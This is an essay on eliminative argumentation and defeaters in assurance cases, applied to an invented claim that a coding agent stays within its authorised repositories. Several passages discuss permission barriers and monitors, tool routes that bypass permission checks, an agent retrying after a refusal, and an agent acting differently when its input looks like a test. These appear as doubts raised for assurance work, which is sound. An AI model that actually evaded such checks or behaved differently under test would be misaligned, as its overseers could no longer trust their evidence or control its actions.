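# Eliminative argumentation and defeaters in arguments that an AI system stays within declared bounds

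## What a defeater is and how an argument by elimination works

Eliminative argumentation is a way of justifying confidence in a claim about a system. The person making the claim lists specific reasons it could be false, which engineers call defeaters, and tries to rule them out one by one. Any that remain limit the confidence. The method comes from software safety engineering. Researchers at the Software Engineering Institute, a US government-funded centre at Carnegie Mellon University, developed it in publications from 2012 to 2015, drawing on philosophers of reasoning and, through them, on Francis Bacon.

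For AI systems, the method is most useful with bound claims, which are claims that a system cannot or does not exceed a declared limit under stated conditions. An example is the claim that an AI agent cannot write to any machine outside a test network. Such a claim can fail in many ways, and no single observation can establish it.

### The parts of an assurance case

Engineers usually set out a claim of this sort in an assurance case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system has a stated property. When the property is safety, they call it a safety case. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein (2012), in *Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence*, compare it to a court case, where evidence such as fingerprints and witnesses is separate from the attorney's argument that it bears on the defendant's guilt. An assurance case has a claim at the top, evidence at the bottom (test results,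 analyses, records of reviews) and inferences that join the two. In their simplest example, the claim that the system is safe rests on two lower claims, that the builders have eliminated hazard A and that they have eliminated hazard B, each with its own evidence.

Writers of assurance cases tend to leave the inference unstated. An argument that goes from "hazards A and B are gone" to "the system is safe" relies on a rule, roughly "if all the hazards are gone, the system is safe", and the conclusion follows only if A and B are the only hazards. The philosopher Stephen Toulmin, on whom the three engineers draw, called such a rule a warrant in 1958 and held that it often needs its own defence.

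### Why favourable instances are weak support for a limit

A record of a system staying within a limit is evidence that it does so, but it can't replace a search for ways the system might exceed the limit. In 2006 a Nimrod military aircraft crashed in Afghanistan, and the inquiry found that everyone involved in the aircraft's safety case had assumed it was "safe anyway" because the fleet had flown for 30 years. *Incremental Assurance Through Eliminative Argumentation* (Diemert, Goodenough and colleagues, 2023) cites the crash as a case of confirmation bias, in which people who set out to show that something is safe find what they are looking for. The flying record was real, but people had relied on it instead of looking for what could go wrong.

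Statistics can measure how strongly a clean record supports a claim. Suppose a company claims that its coding agent A, with fixed weights, tools and memory settings, has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance per task of changing anything outside its authorised repositories in network N over 90 days. The company gives A a long series of trial tasks and sees no violation. If each task independently had a chance p of a violation, the chance of n clean tasks in a row would be (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 1 in 10,000, that chance drops below 1 per cent only after about 46,050 tasks, so the company needs a clean run of that length to reject a worse rate at the 99 per cent level. *Defining Baconian Probability for Use in Assurance Argumentation* (Graydon, 2016) reproduces a similar example from the Software Engineering Institute, in which a tester needs 4,603 failure-free runs to claim a failure chance below 1 in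 1,000 with 99 per cent statistical certainty. No finite number of clean tasks is enough to establish that A *never* leaves its repositories, but one violation refutes that claim.

A company may well be able to run 46,050 trial tasks. The bigger problem is that the formula holds only if the trial tasks are a random draw from the tasks A will meet in network N. If every trial repository has its permissions set correctly but a few of the real ones do not, the trials never test A on a repository with incorrect permissions, and repeating them ten times would not change that.

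### Three kinds of defeater

Arguments from evidence to a claim about a system are defeasible, meaning that new information can undermine a conclusion even when the premises supported it well. Goodenough and colleagues write the general form as "if E then (usually) C unless R, S, T, …", where E is the evidence, C is the claim, and R, S and T are defeaters. They end the list with dots because nobody can be sure of having listed every defeater.

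John Pollock introduced the basic taxonomy of defeaters in work from 1970 and 1974. His standard example, repeated in *Defeasible Reasoning with Variable Degrees of Justification* (Pollock 2001), is an object that looks red, which is a good but defeasible reason to believe that it is red. If a reliable friend who has handled the object in daylight reports that it is white, the report is a reason to deny the conclusion, and Pollock calls it a rebutting defeater. If instead red lamps are shining on the object, its looking red no longer justifies the belief, because red lamps can make a white thing look red. Pollock calls this an undercutting defeater because it removes the connection between looking red and being red without giving a reason to think the object is not red, since red things look red under red light too.

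A reviewer who establishes a rebutting defeater has shown that the system breaks its limit, while one who establishes an undercutting defeater has shown only that the argument fails to prove that the system keeps to it. Since the system may still be within its limit in the second case, a developer cannot answer an undercutting defeater by pointing out that nothing bad has happened yet, because the reviewer did not claim otherwise.

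Pollock held that rebutting and undercutting defeaters were the only kinds. Others had proposed "specificity" defeaters, by which an argument from more information beats an argument from less, but he replied that every convincing example of one was a case of undercutting. The assurance engineers add a third kind, the undermining defeater, which attacks the evidence itself. They take it from the argumentation theorist Henry Prakken. Goodenough and colleagues show all three on an argument adapted from Toulmin, that Harry is a British citizen because he was born in Bermuda. If Harry has renounced his citizenship, the conclusion is false (rebutting). If both his parents were foreigners not legally settled in Bermuda, birth there does not by itself make him British, though he may have become British later by another route (undercutting). If Harry was born in London, the premise is false, whether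 or not he is a citizen (undermining). Goodenough and colleagues define a rebutting defeater slightly more strictly than Pollock does, as a condition under which the claim is certainly false rather than just a reason to deny it.

Pollock does not need the third kind because he treats a premise as the conclusion of an earlier step. A doubt about the premise therefore rebuts or undercuts that earlier step, which in turn casts doubt on the steps that depend on it. Engineers have a practical reason to keep the third kind separate, because their evidence comes in documents, such as test reports and logs, and people can question where each document came from. Diemert and colleagues give a typical example in which all the tests passed, but the system tested is not the one deployed.

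Whether a doubt undermines or undercuts depends on how the evidence is worded. *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument* (Goodenough, 2015) counts a doubt about how testers selected the tests as undermining when the evidence is supposed to be a random selection from the system's operational use. It counts the doubt that the tests missed important conditions as undercutting. For agent A, "the trial tasks were unlike the real ones" undermines the evidence if the company presented the tasks as a random sample of the work in network N. If the company reported only that 46,050 tasks ran clean, that report could be true even if the tasks were unlike the real ones, so the same doubt undercuts the step from the report to the claim. The label matters little as long as somebody has raised the doubt.

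### Counting instances and ruling out alternatives

The idea that support comes from removing doubts predates software. In 1620 Francis Bacon proposed a method for finding general rules of nature, which Graydon summarises. To study heat, an investigator would make separate tables of cases where heat occurs, such as the sun's rays at noon in summer, similar cases where it is absent, and cases where it occurs in different degrees. The investigator would then look for something that is present when heat is present, absent when it is absent, and rises and falls with it, rejecting candidates that fail any of these tests. Bacon scorned induction that merely lists positive instances. He thought that a rule gains strength with the number of relevant circumstances in which it has held, and that a single counterexample refutes it. He planned to give a more exact account in a later volume but never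 did.

The twentieth-century philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen explained argument by elimination through Karl von Frisch's work on whether bees can tell colours apart. Von Frisch put a transparent source of sugar on a piece of blue cardboard and watched whether the bees came back to it. They could come back a thousand times without settling the question, because they might be finding the sugar by its smell or by the shape of its source. So von Frisch varied the shape, the odour and other features to see whether any of them explained the bees' return better than colour did. "The bees go by smell" is an undercutting defeater because it breaks the step from the observation that bees return to the conclusion that they see colour, without disputing the observation or showing that bees are colour-blind. Finding that a change of odour made no difference to the bees would eliminate this defeater.

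Cohen generalised this into the method of relevant variables. Each field of enquiry has a list of the kinds of circumstance that have proved able to falsify its generalisations, with the most dangerous first. An investigator tests a hypothesis against the first, then against the first and second together, and so on. The last test the hypothesis passes determines its grade. Repeating a test can never raise the grade, but can lower it if the repeat shows that an earlier pass was a mistake.

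Cohen applied the same thought to statistical hypotheses, which makes it relevant to agent A. A larger sample gives the estimate a higher confidence coefficient but takes more time and money. The grade of support depends instead on whether the estimate holds up as the investigator varies the circumstances. A bound like 1 in 10,000 seems to need both, because the company needs the large sample to justify so small a number and the variation to know what the number measures.

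An argument by elimination establishes its claim only if the list of rivals it rules out is complete. Philosophers still disagree about how far such reasoning can justify a conclusion. McCoy (2020) argues in *Meta-Empirical Support for Eliminative Reasoning* that defenders of eliminative reasoning have mostly used too narrow a notion of evidence, and so have justified it only on heuristic or pragmatic grounds. McCoy would also admit "meta-empirical" evidence, which is roughly evidence about the state of the enquiry and not only about its object. Engineers do something similar when they respond to doubts about whether a list of failure modes is complete. They can cite experienced analysts and a systematic procedure, as Diemert and colleagues do, but some doubt remains in the case.

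### How the Software Engineering Institute made it a method

In their 2012 report, Goodenough and colleagues combine the two lines of thought. They use defeasible reasoning to identify the kinds of doubt to look for, and they take from Bacon and Cohen the principle that confidence grows as doubts are eliminated. They demonstrate the approach on a toy program made of four blocks of code. The claim is that no block contains an "egregious" error, meaning one that shows up every time the faulty statement runs. A single test runs blocks 1, 2 and 4 without trouble.

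There are four rebutting defeaters here, one for each block ("there is an egregious error in block 3"), and the one test eliminates three of them. Repeating the test eliminates no more, so block 3 stays in doubt. In eliminative argumentation, a test that eliminates no defeater is called irrelevant. The undermining defeaters concern the test report. Someone may have wrongly judged the test a success, the result may belong to an older version of the program, or the record of which blocks ran may be wrong. The larger claim, that the *program* has no egregious error, also has an undercutting defeater, which is that some blocks have not been identified. Confidence is then expressed as the number of defeaters eliminated out of those identified, a measure that has its own problems.

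*Eliminative Induction*, a short 2013 conference paper by Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, turned this into a diagram, the confidence map, in which claims, evidence, inference rules and defeaters appear as separate boxes. By convention, rebutting and undercutting defeaters begin with "Unless", and undermining defeaters begin with "But". Each defeater then reads as an interruption of the sentence above it, which makes it hard to write a vague one. Defeaters in this style for the invented claim about agent A might read as follows.

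| Kind | Target | Example (invented) | If it is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | the claim | Unless A changes files in a shared library outside its list in 1 task out of 500 | the claim is false |
| Undermining | a piece of evidence | But the change log leaves out edits that A makes through one of its tools | the log no longer counts as evidence of a clean run |
| Undercutting | the inference | Unless the repositories in network N change during the 90 days in ways that the trials did not include | the trials were clean, and the claim may still be false |

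The paper's example is the claim that the keypad markings on a medical device are unambiguous. One piece of evidence is a set of logs that show no user errors. A conventional assurance case would stop there, but the confidence map also lists doubts: the logs may be inaccurate, there may have been too few trials to reveal an ambiguity, and the users or the conditions of use may have been untypical. The doubts about users and conditions remain unanswered in the map. Goodenough and colleagues conclude that, in this kind of reasoning, a successful test result is meaningful only when someone can name the doubt it removes.

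A critic can always raise another doubt, so the method needs a rule for stopping. In the 2013 paper, a branch may end when a claim or defeater is so obvious that no further doubt about it is credible, and a shaded circle marks the end. In one branch of the keypad example, a design review found no ambiguities, and a critic objects that the review itself may have been deficient. The branch ends with the reply that the review followed accepted practice. *Eliminative Argumentation*, the institute's full account, published as a report in 2015, separates two kinds of ending that the shaded circle had covered. As Graydon describes it, a writer marks an inference rule "OK" when the rule is a tautology and so cannot have an undercutting defeater. An example is the step from "every block ran without an egregious error" to "no block contains one". The writer uses "assumed OK" when raising another doubt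 merely seems unproductive, which is a judgement that a reviewer may contest.

Eliminative argumentation originally did not let a claim rest on sub-claims. Diemert and colleagues, two of whom helped invent the method, now allow this because complex claims are easier to argue in pieces. A defeater can end up eliminated (shown not to apply), sustained (shown to be true) or open (not yet settled). Diemert and colleagues also mark a defeater "Res", for residual, when nobody has eliminated it and a named person has accepted it, with reasons.

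Some companies have adopted the method. BlackBerry QNX, which makes an operating system for safety-critical products, used eliminative induction for its 2018 certification after several years of more conventional assurance cases. The company thinks the technique makes a case more honest, but this is one developer's impression of its own work.

### An electric light

*Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation in Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) uses a small example to show how elimination works and how it can go wrong. An electrician has installed a new light and wants assurance that it is OK. The argument by elimination starts with the opposite claim, that the light is faulty. A light can be faulty because of its bulb, its switch or its wiring. The electrician produces evidence against each, which refutes the claim that the light is faulty. Since "not faulty" means the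 same as "OK", the original claim holds.

The logic is simple enough to write down. Let F mean that the light is faulty, and let B, S and W mean that the bulb, the switch or the wiring is at fault. The argument needs the premise

F ⇒ (B or S or W),

that is, every faulty light is faulty in one of these three places. Given that premise, refuting B, S and W refutes F. If a light can fail in some fourth way, refuting all three refutes nothing. The converse premise, (B or S or W) ⇒ F, does a different job. An investigator who finds a bad switch needs it in order to conclude that the light is faulty, and it may not hold, since a worn switch can still work. Bloomfield and colleagues warn about this second step in particular. From "if all the parts are sound, the system is safe" it does not follow that one unsound part makes the system unsafe. A writer who turns a positive argument into a negative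 one by that route commits the fallacy of denying the antecedent, unless the relation holds in both directions.

They then add the doubt that the bulb, switch and wiring may all be fine today but one of them may fail next week. This is an undercutting defeater because it disputes the assumption that three checks on the present state of the parts are enough, while leaving the electrician's evidence undisputed.

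The doubt splits into three again, one for each part, and the example follows up only the one about the bulb. A new bulb has a long life if it is an LED or if its label promises 10,000 hours. The evidence is that this bulb is an LED, so the doubt that it will soon wear out is eliminated. Nobody has checked how long the switch or the wiring will last, however, so the larger doubt remains open. In this scheme, an open defeater is enough to withdraw support from whatever it attacks and from everything that rests on that. The claim that the light is OK therefore loses its support, even though the electrician has checked every part, found them all sound, and eliminated one of the three new doubts.

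The paper traces the problem to the word "OK", which nobody had defined. Most people who ask whether a light is OK want it to keep working for a while. The revised case would claim that the light works now and can be expected to keep working for a specified time under a specified pattern of use, possibly with a stated probability. It would then argue for the present and the future in separate branches. The invented claim about agent A would have the same problem if the company dropped the words "for 90 days", because a clean set of trials this week would then have to support a claim with no end date.

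## Stating the bound and choosing the form of the argument

The case for the electric light failed because one word was undefined, and a company's claim that "agent A stays in scope" leaves several terms undefined. Nobody can refute the claim until it specifies what the scope is, which version of A it covers and whether a single lapse counts against it. The first step in an argument by elimination is therefore to rewrite the claim so that someone could show it to be false.

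Engineers in other fields state bounds with numbers and conditions. The Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at the European laboratory CERN, has a protection system that must remove the particle beams from the ring before they damage the machine. *Assurance Case Arguments in the Large*, by Millet, Diemert and colleagues, sets out an assurance case for this system. It includes the claim that a subsystem will pass on the loss of the "beam permit", the signal that lets the machine keep running, in less than 100 microseconds. An engineer could refute this claim by timing the subsystem. Published teaching examples tend to use claims like "All hazards have been identified", which no measurement could settle.

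A good bound may also tolerate some failure. Diemert and colleagues work through a fragment of a safety case for a Canadian air traffic control system in which each aircraft is supposed to have its own radar code. If two aircraft share a code, a controller's display may show one aircraft's altitude as the other's. Duplicates are not especially rare, so a claim that codes are always unique would be false. Controllers and pilots normally sort duplicates out, and the claim in the fragment is only that codes are unique "over a tolerable interval of X seconds". The published version gives X no value, so nobody can test the claim yet.

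### What a bound claim has to fix

The invented claim about agent A is "agent A stays in scope" with phrases added. Each phrase removes an ambiguity that could lead two people to disagree about whether A had failed, and also narrows what the company is promising.

| Phrase | Reading it rules out | What the claim no longer covers |
|---|---|---|
| agent A (fixed weights, tools and memory settings) | the claim is about the bare model, or about every later version with the same name | a retrained A, or A with a new tool |
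| in network N | A stays in scope wherever it runs | the same agent on a customer's network |
| changes anything | whether A strayed depends on what it was trying to do | reading files elsewhere, or giving bad advice |
| outside its authorised repositories | the scope is whatever the user probably had in mind | damage inside the authorised repositories |
| at most 1 in 10,000 per task | A never strays, or hardly ever does | a promise that no violation will happen |
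| for 90 days | A stays in scope for good | day 91 onwards |

An AI model on its own is a set of weights that turns input into output. Agent A is that model together with its tools, its memory and its scaffolding, which is the software that gives the model tasks, runs its commands and returns the results. The company should make its claim about the whole agent, because A changes files through its tools, and a claim about the model alone would have to hold for any tool someone might attach later. Memory needs particular care because its contents grow as A works, even though the claim fixes its settings. By day 80, A may be acting on notes it wrote on day 3, whereas the trials tested an agent with an emptier memory. The company could clear the memory after each task or run some trials with a full memory.

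The wording leaves out who gives A its tasks. "In network N" settles this only if the company's description of N lists the people and programs that may assign work there. Engineers who know the repositories, a contractor in the first week of the job, and someone who wants A to misbehave will all write different instructions. A company that means to exclude deliberate misuse has to state the exclusion, or a reviewer may fairly treat misuse as covered by the claim.

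"Changes anything" also needs a definition. Suppose A edits a file inside an authorised repository, and an automatic build process then copies the result to a server elsewhere. The company has to decide before the trials whether this indirect change to the server counts, because a log of A's own edits will not show it. Using one word for each meaning also helps. Viger, Joyce and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Usefulness of Assurance Cases*, describe early drafts of the CERN case in which "signal", "communicate" and "provide" all meant passing information from one subsystem to another. Reviewers could not tell whether the writers intended a difference.

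Violations can still happen when the rate is within the bound. At 20 tasks a day, A does 1,800 tasks in 90 days. If the rate is exactly at the bound and the tasks are independent, the chance of at least one violation is about 16 per cent. At 1,000 tasks a day, A does 90,000, and the company should expect about nine violations. Estimating how often something will go wrong in network N therefore requires the number of tasks as well as the rate. A stray comment in somebody else's file and a deleted database also count as one violation each, so a company that cares about the size of the damage needs a separate claim about that.

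A single violation does not refute a claim about a rate, so the company should decide in advance how many violations would. If A's true violation rate were exactly at the bound, two or more violations would occur in 1,800 tasks only about 1.4 per cent of the time. The company might therefore commit to withdrawing the claim after a second violation.

The claim should also state whether the rate is an average over all tasks. Suppose that 1 task in 20 involves moving code between repositories, and that A breaks its limit in 1 of every 1,000 such tasks and never in other tasks. The average rate is then 1 in 20,000, so the claim is true as an average, although A breaks its limit on those tasks ten times as often as the bound seems to allow.

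The claim also needs a list of changes that void it, such as new weights, a new tool, a different permission system or a new group of users. A void claim isn't necessarily false. If the company retrains A on day 40, the claim no longer covers the agent it is running, but nobody has shown that the old A broke its limit. Restricting the claim to 90 days helps guard against slow changes that nobody would think to list, such as repositories gradually becoming less like the ones in the trials.

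A company can misuse this list of conditions, perhaps without noticing. If the claim holds only "provided that every repository has correct permissions", then a violation caused by a wrong permission no longer refutes it. The claim is much harder to refute only because it excludes one of the likeliest failures. For each condition, a reviewer can ask whether the company would notice that it had stopped holding before a violation, only afterwards, or not at all.

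### Cannot, does not and is prevented from

People often say that an AI system "cannot" do something when they mean one of three things. The system *cannot* do it if it lacks the capability. It *does not* do it if it has the capability but avoids the action under stated conditions. It *is prevented from* doing it if barriers outside the model, such as permissions, an isolated network or a monitor, stop it even when it tries.

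A claim of inability is the strongest of these, because a system without the capability will stay within its limit even when its users or surroundings change. One demonstration of the capability, by any tester in any setting, refutes the claim. Many doubts about it concern elicitation, testers' efforts to bring out the most a system can do. If the testers gave the model poor instructions, too little time or the wrong tools, its failure does not show that it lacks the capability. This is an undercutting defeater, because it weakens the inference from the test to the claim even if the test report is accurate. Another doubt is that someone may later retrain the model or build better scaffolding for it.

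An argument that agent A lacks the skill to write outside its repositories would fail, because a coding agent that can edit a file in one repository has the skill to edit a file in another. An engineer who says that A "cannot" write outside its repositories almost certainly means that the permissions would stop it, and tests of the model's skill don't show whether they would.

A claim about how A behaves can be doubted because conditions in use may differ from those in the trials. People in network N may make requests that the trial tasks didn't include, or A may act differently when its input looks like a test. Showing that A can edit other files does not refute the claim, because nobody disputed that it can.

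When the claim is about a barrier, the evidence and the doubts concern the barrier itself. One repository may have the wrong permissions. A tool may make changes by a route that the permission system does not check, or an administrator may turn the check off during maintenance and forget to turn it back on. New model weights matter less than they do for the other claims, but they still matter, because a barrier that held against a weak agent has not yet been tested against a stronger one.

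The claim in the running example is about an outcome, a change to files outside A's repositories, so evidence about behaviour and evidence about barriers can both support it. Let *a* be the chance per task that A attempts such a change, whether by mistake or not, and *b* the chance that the barriers let an attempt through. If A makes at most one attempt per task, the chance of a violation per task is *a* × *b*. If *a* is 1 in 200 and *b* is 1 in 50, that chance is exactly 1 in 10,000.

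This works only if *b* is the failure rate for the attempts A makes. Suppose 1 repository in 50 has the wrong permissions, and the careless person who set those repositories up also gave A a confusing list of what it may edit in them. A would then make most of its mistakes in the unprotected repositories. *b* would be close to 1, and the violation rate would be close to 1 in 200, or fifty times the bound, even though the company had measured both numbers correctly.

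### The eliminative case and the positive case

Once the claim is written down, the company has to choose how to argue for it. Bloomfield and colleagues, who develop Assurance 2.0, a method and software for assurance cases, distinguish the two forms of argument by the role of defeaters in each.

An exact defeater is the negation of the claim it points to, so refuting it establishes the claim, which has no other support. An eliminative case puts an exact defeater at or near the top. For agent A it would be "in network N, over the 90 days, the chance that A changes something outside its authorised repositories is more than 1 in 10,000 per task". Underneath, the writer lists the ways this could be true and refutes them.

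Negations are easy to get wrong in ordinary language. "A will leave its repositories" is not the negation of the bound, because A might leave them once and still keep to the rate. Refuting "A often leaves its repositories" would not establish the bound either, since a rate of 1 in 5,000 is hardly "often" but is still twice what the claim allows. Software is little help with this. The tool for Assurance 2.0 treats a defeater as the negation of the claim once the user marks it as exact.

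A positive case argues for the claim directly. For agent A, the company might argue that the permission system refuses every write to a repository that is not on A's list, that administrators keep the list correct, and that A seldom attempts such a write. It would give evidence for each of these points and explain why together they keep the rate below 1 in 10,000. Writers and reviewers can record doubts about a positive case as exploratory defeaters, which they can attach to any part of it, including a piece of evidence, a step of reasoning or another defeater. An exploratory defeater can start out as vague as "I think there's something missing here" and be made more specific later. A more useful one for agent A would be "the permission tests ran on a copy of network N". If that is true, the claim could still be true, but it loses its support until the company repairs the case.

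Bloomfield and colleagues describe exploratory defeaters as closer to commentary on the main argument, whereas an exact defeater is a step within it. Once an exploratory defeater has been refuted, the developers can hide it or keep it as a note for later readers who may have the same worry. The main argument works without it, but an eliminative case has no argument left if the developers remove its exact defeater.

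A positive case usually joins its claims with "and", because all of them have to hold, whereas a negative case joins them with "or", because one way of failing is enough. Bloomfield and colleagues show how this difference can mislead when a system has two redundant components, either of which can keep it safe. Arguing that the first *or* the second works, and then proving only one of them, is not enough, because nobody knows in advance which component will be working when the system needs it. The case has to cover the first alone, the second alone, and both together, since two working components can interfere with each other.

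Agent A might have a similar pair of barriers: permissions, and a monitor that reverses any forbidden change it detects. The company would need to show that each is enough on its own. It would also need to check how the two interact, for example whether the monitor has permission to reverse changes in the repositories it protects.

Bloomfield and colleagues explain only briefly why they favour the positive form. Their standard for a finished case is that no credible new information would change the verdict. Developers who meet that standard have refuted every exploratory defeater, or in exceptional cases accepted it as a residual risk, before they hand the case over. Regulated industries also have several layers of review, which ought to catch undue optimism. They quote a colleague as saying that "an assurance argument is a brief, not a debate", although they add that evaluators may want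 to know which contrary views the developers considered.

They concede that contrary claims help against confirmation bias, and that anyone who refutes a defeater in a positive case is already reasoning by elimination. They also hold that the positive and eliminative forms have the same meaning, so people who prefer elimination can put an exact defeater near the top of the case and argue from there.

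The case for eliminative argumentation rests mostly on how people behave. Diemert and colleagues argue that ordinary notations leave room for confirmation bias because they do not emphasise doubt and cannot show residual risk. They admit that listing doubts does not cure the bias by itself, since somebody still has to argue that the list is complete. Goodenough and colleagues (2013) found no agreed way to decide how much confidence a case deserves, and wanted a justified basis for doing so.

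If the positive and eliminative forms are logically equivalent, the choice depends on which makes people look harder for flaws. Elimination has an advantage for claims about behaviour. A limit is a statement about what does not happen, so a writer who argues for it directly has little evidence except clean runs. But engineers can explain how a barrier they built blocks a write, and a positive argument shows that explanation more clearly than a list of refuted failures would. A sensible case for agent A would probably argue positively about its permissions, with exploratory defeaters attached, and by elimination about its behaviour.

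Engineers who practise eliminative argumentation already mix the forms in this way. The top claim of the CERN case is positive: the protection system protects the collider against damage from beam losses. The case divides this claim into four sub-claims, one for each subsystem, and introduces defeaters lower down. It has 146 claims and 105 defeaters, and looks more like a positive case with an unusual number of doubts written into it than an argument that starts from "the system is unsafe".

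### What engineers report from practice

The 2015 report that set out the method demonstrated it on three artificial examples of about 30 nodes (boxes in the diagram) each. Much of what is publicly known about larger cases comes from Critical Systems Labs, a Canadian company that specialises in assurance cases and makes an editor for drawing them. Its engineers Diemert and Joyce wrote about seven industrial cases in 2020. According to Viger and colleagues, the four automotive cases had 149, 257, 484 and 513 nodes, the two rail cases had 40 and 95, and the industrial control case had 14. Diemert and Joyce reported that the method increased confidence in the cases and helped independent assessors, but outsiders cannot check these lessons because they are informal and the complete cases are not public.

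The CERN case, which is publicly available, was partly an attempt to fix this. Three engineers from the company and a doctoral student built it from twelve public documents. The work took about 92 workdays over about three months. Viger and colleagues count 506 nodes in the case, and Millet and colleagues count 509. The developers sorted the 105 defeaters by how well the documents dealt with each, and three senior CERN experts then checked the result.

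The experts judged 104 of the 105 defeaters relevant. They already knew about some 90 per cent of these, as one would expect for a machine that has run for years. Viger and colleagues say that the public documents do not deal with the other ten in detail. Millet and colleagues call these ten unmitigated risks in the protection system. The first description is safer, because the team worked from public documents and CERN may have dealt with some of these doubts elsewhere.

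Viger and colleagues also calculate that the developers found 94 per cent of the relevant defeaters, or 102 out of 108. The CERN experts found the other six when they reviewed the finished argument. Neither number includes defeaters that both groups missed, so the true share could be lower. Viger and colleagues call the 92 workdays of effort negligible compared with the ten years and roughly 200 million dollars that went into the protection system. The same effort would not be negligible for a company that plans to run a coding agent for 90 days.

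In the CERN work, the developers of the branch on beam dumping claimed that its components would safely absorb lost beams. This was true at normal beam density, but the dumping system does not control density. Someone recorded this doubt as a defeater, and the team answered it with material from the branch on beam monitoring. The team made six such links between branches, all underneath defeaters. The company's claim about agent A also depends on other people's work, including the work of whoever keeps the list of authorised repositories.

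*Experience with Assurance Case Preparation* (Hobbs, 2019) gives BlackBerry QNX's account of certifying its operating system in 2018. The company had prepared six earlier assurance cases for the same system, each in two notations, and all had satisfied the auditors. With eliminative argumentation it needed only one version, and it found more than twenty problems that the earlier work had missed. Some were trivial. Others took time to fix, and for these the company filed thirteen requests with the certification body, each admitting a departure from the standard and giving a plan to correct it.

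Hobbs describes how some of the problems came out. Programmers at the company must publish the results of an automatic code check whenever they put a change up for review. They said they followed this rule, and an audit of randomly chosen reviews supported this. But when they were asked whether they could think of any occasion when somebody had not followed it, some said it had bothered them for a while that people did not always publish new results after a reviewer sent code back for changes. In another case, engineers deliberately doubted whether the company's bulletin on safety-related bugs reached customers on time, and it turned out that it sometimes did not.

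A third doubt concerned tests in which engineers insert faults into the core of the operating system. The engineers could not show that these faults resembled random faults in the field, so the company began making the tests more realistic. The company that runs agent A would face the same problem with its trial tasks.

Hobbs notes that ordinary audits could have found every problem he describes, but did not. His account compares one year with earlier years at one company, so it cannot separate the effect of the notation from the effect of reversing the question, which any company could do without drawing a diagram.

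The air traffic control fragment is smaller, and Diemert and colleagues simplified it for publication. They cite software tests, simulations and field data to show that the software detects duplicate codes in time, but they have no analysis showing that the simulations covered the hazardous situations already identified. They conclude that they cannot eliminate, with high confidence, the doubt about aircraft arriving with a duplicate code, which is an ending readers of safety cases seldom see.

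These are all experience reports, and none of them had two teams argue about the same system, one by elimination and the other with a conventional case. Viger and colleagues left such comparisons out of their study. They also expect the method to work less well on systems that are less mature and less well documented than CERN's, and a new AI agent is likely to be both.

### What safety cases for frontier AI lack

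Safety cases for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) have attracted wide interest since 2024. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) compare this work with practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and find that it uses the term "safety case" but omits much of the method.

Their main complaint is that safety arguments in the AI literature are mostly about the moment of release, whereas engineers in established industries begin a safety case when development begins and maintain it until the system goes out of service. The AI arguments amount to saying that the developer tested the system and could not find anything wrong. Their example is an aircraft, which is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, not because it didn't crash in testing.

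They also find claims that rest on evidence with no argument connecting the two. Their example, from a published template for a cyber inability argument, is the claim that the AI system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack". The wording is also ambiguous. "Poses no risk" could mean that the model lacks the skill, that it declines to use it or that safeguards would stop it, and tests of skill support only the first reading.

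Feakins and colleagues also want more work on hazards. Some AI safety cases consider only catastrophes, which one framework defines by billions of dollars of damage or thousands of deaths. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a system that pursues the wrong goal becomes a hazard only when the expected damage reaches that level, and who would decide. They want developers to record how they handled each risk they could not remove, and a named owner to decide whether to accept the remaining risk. In UK practice, the test for that decision is whether the cost of reducing the risk further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

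Their paper critiques other people's writing and does not test the approach it recommends. The top claim of their own illustrative case, "Frontier AI System does not lead to catastrophic impact", does not specify an environment, rate or period. The claim would be hard to disprove before a catastrophe happened.

The complaint about timing does apply to the running example, which covers 90 days of use but not how the company built agent A or set up the network. The company could answer the complaint without widening the claim, by supporting the claim with evidence from earlier stages. For example, it might have records showing that administrators create every new repository from a template with the permissions already set, which would help to answer the doubt about permission errors in the real repositories.

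## Searching for defeaters

Once the company has fixed its claim about agent A and chosen how to argue for it, someone has to find reasons the claim could be false. Engineers have less of a procedure for this than for drawing the diagrams. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases*, report that some organisations make a single pass through the argument while others return several times to its riskier parts, and that the results depend on the judgement and creativity of the people searching. There are several kinds of search, and each tends to find doubts that the others miss. It makes sense for the company's own team to examine the argument and the system first, and to bring in outsiders once it has dealt with the obvious gaps.

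### Walking the argument node by node

*Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (Shahandashti, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2023) extracts the rules of eliminative argumentation from the method's documentation, including which of the three kinds of defeater attaches to which kind of node. An analyst can therefore go through the diagram from the top, ask how each node could fail, and write each answer in the "Unless" or "But" form.

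Part of the invented case for agent A might claim that A attempts a forbidden change in at most 1 task out of 200, cite a log of the trial tasks as evidence, and multiply this rate by the chance that the barriers let an attempt through. Against the claim, the analyst might write "Unless A makes more attempts in tasks that last for hours than in the short tasks of the trials". Against the log, the analyst might write "But the log records only the attempts that the permission system refused". Against the multiplication, the analyst might write "Unless A tries again after a refusal", because the formula assumes at most one attempt per task.

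Unstated assumptions are harder to find this way. One claim in the case for the Large Hadron Collider's protection system relies on equipment that detects the loss of a 10-megahertz signal. *CoDefeater* (Gohar and Lutz, 2024) describes how the analysts questioned whether this was the right signal to monitor, since a similar signal might make the equipment wrongly report that the beam could keep running. Nothing in the claim's wording suggested that the choice of signal was open to doubt. It helps to write down the assumptions behind each node before asking how it could fail. In A's case, relying on the log assumes that a "change" is an edit to a file, although altering a repository's settings is also a change.

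The answers to doubts need checking for defeaters too. If the company replies to the doubt about the log with a second log from the storage servers, it adds new evidence and a new inference, and either can fail. The walk also covers only what is in the diagram. If nobody thought of the shared build server when drawing the diagram, no node will prompt a question about it.

### Guide words from hazard analysis

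Hazard analysis starts from the system and can fill that gap. Gohar and Hunter's group contrast fault trees, which engineers use to find events that lead to a hazard, and failure mode analysis, which they use to find the consequences of each failure, with the search for defeaters, which examines the argument for weak points.

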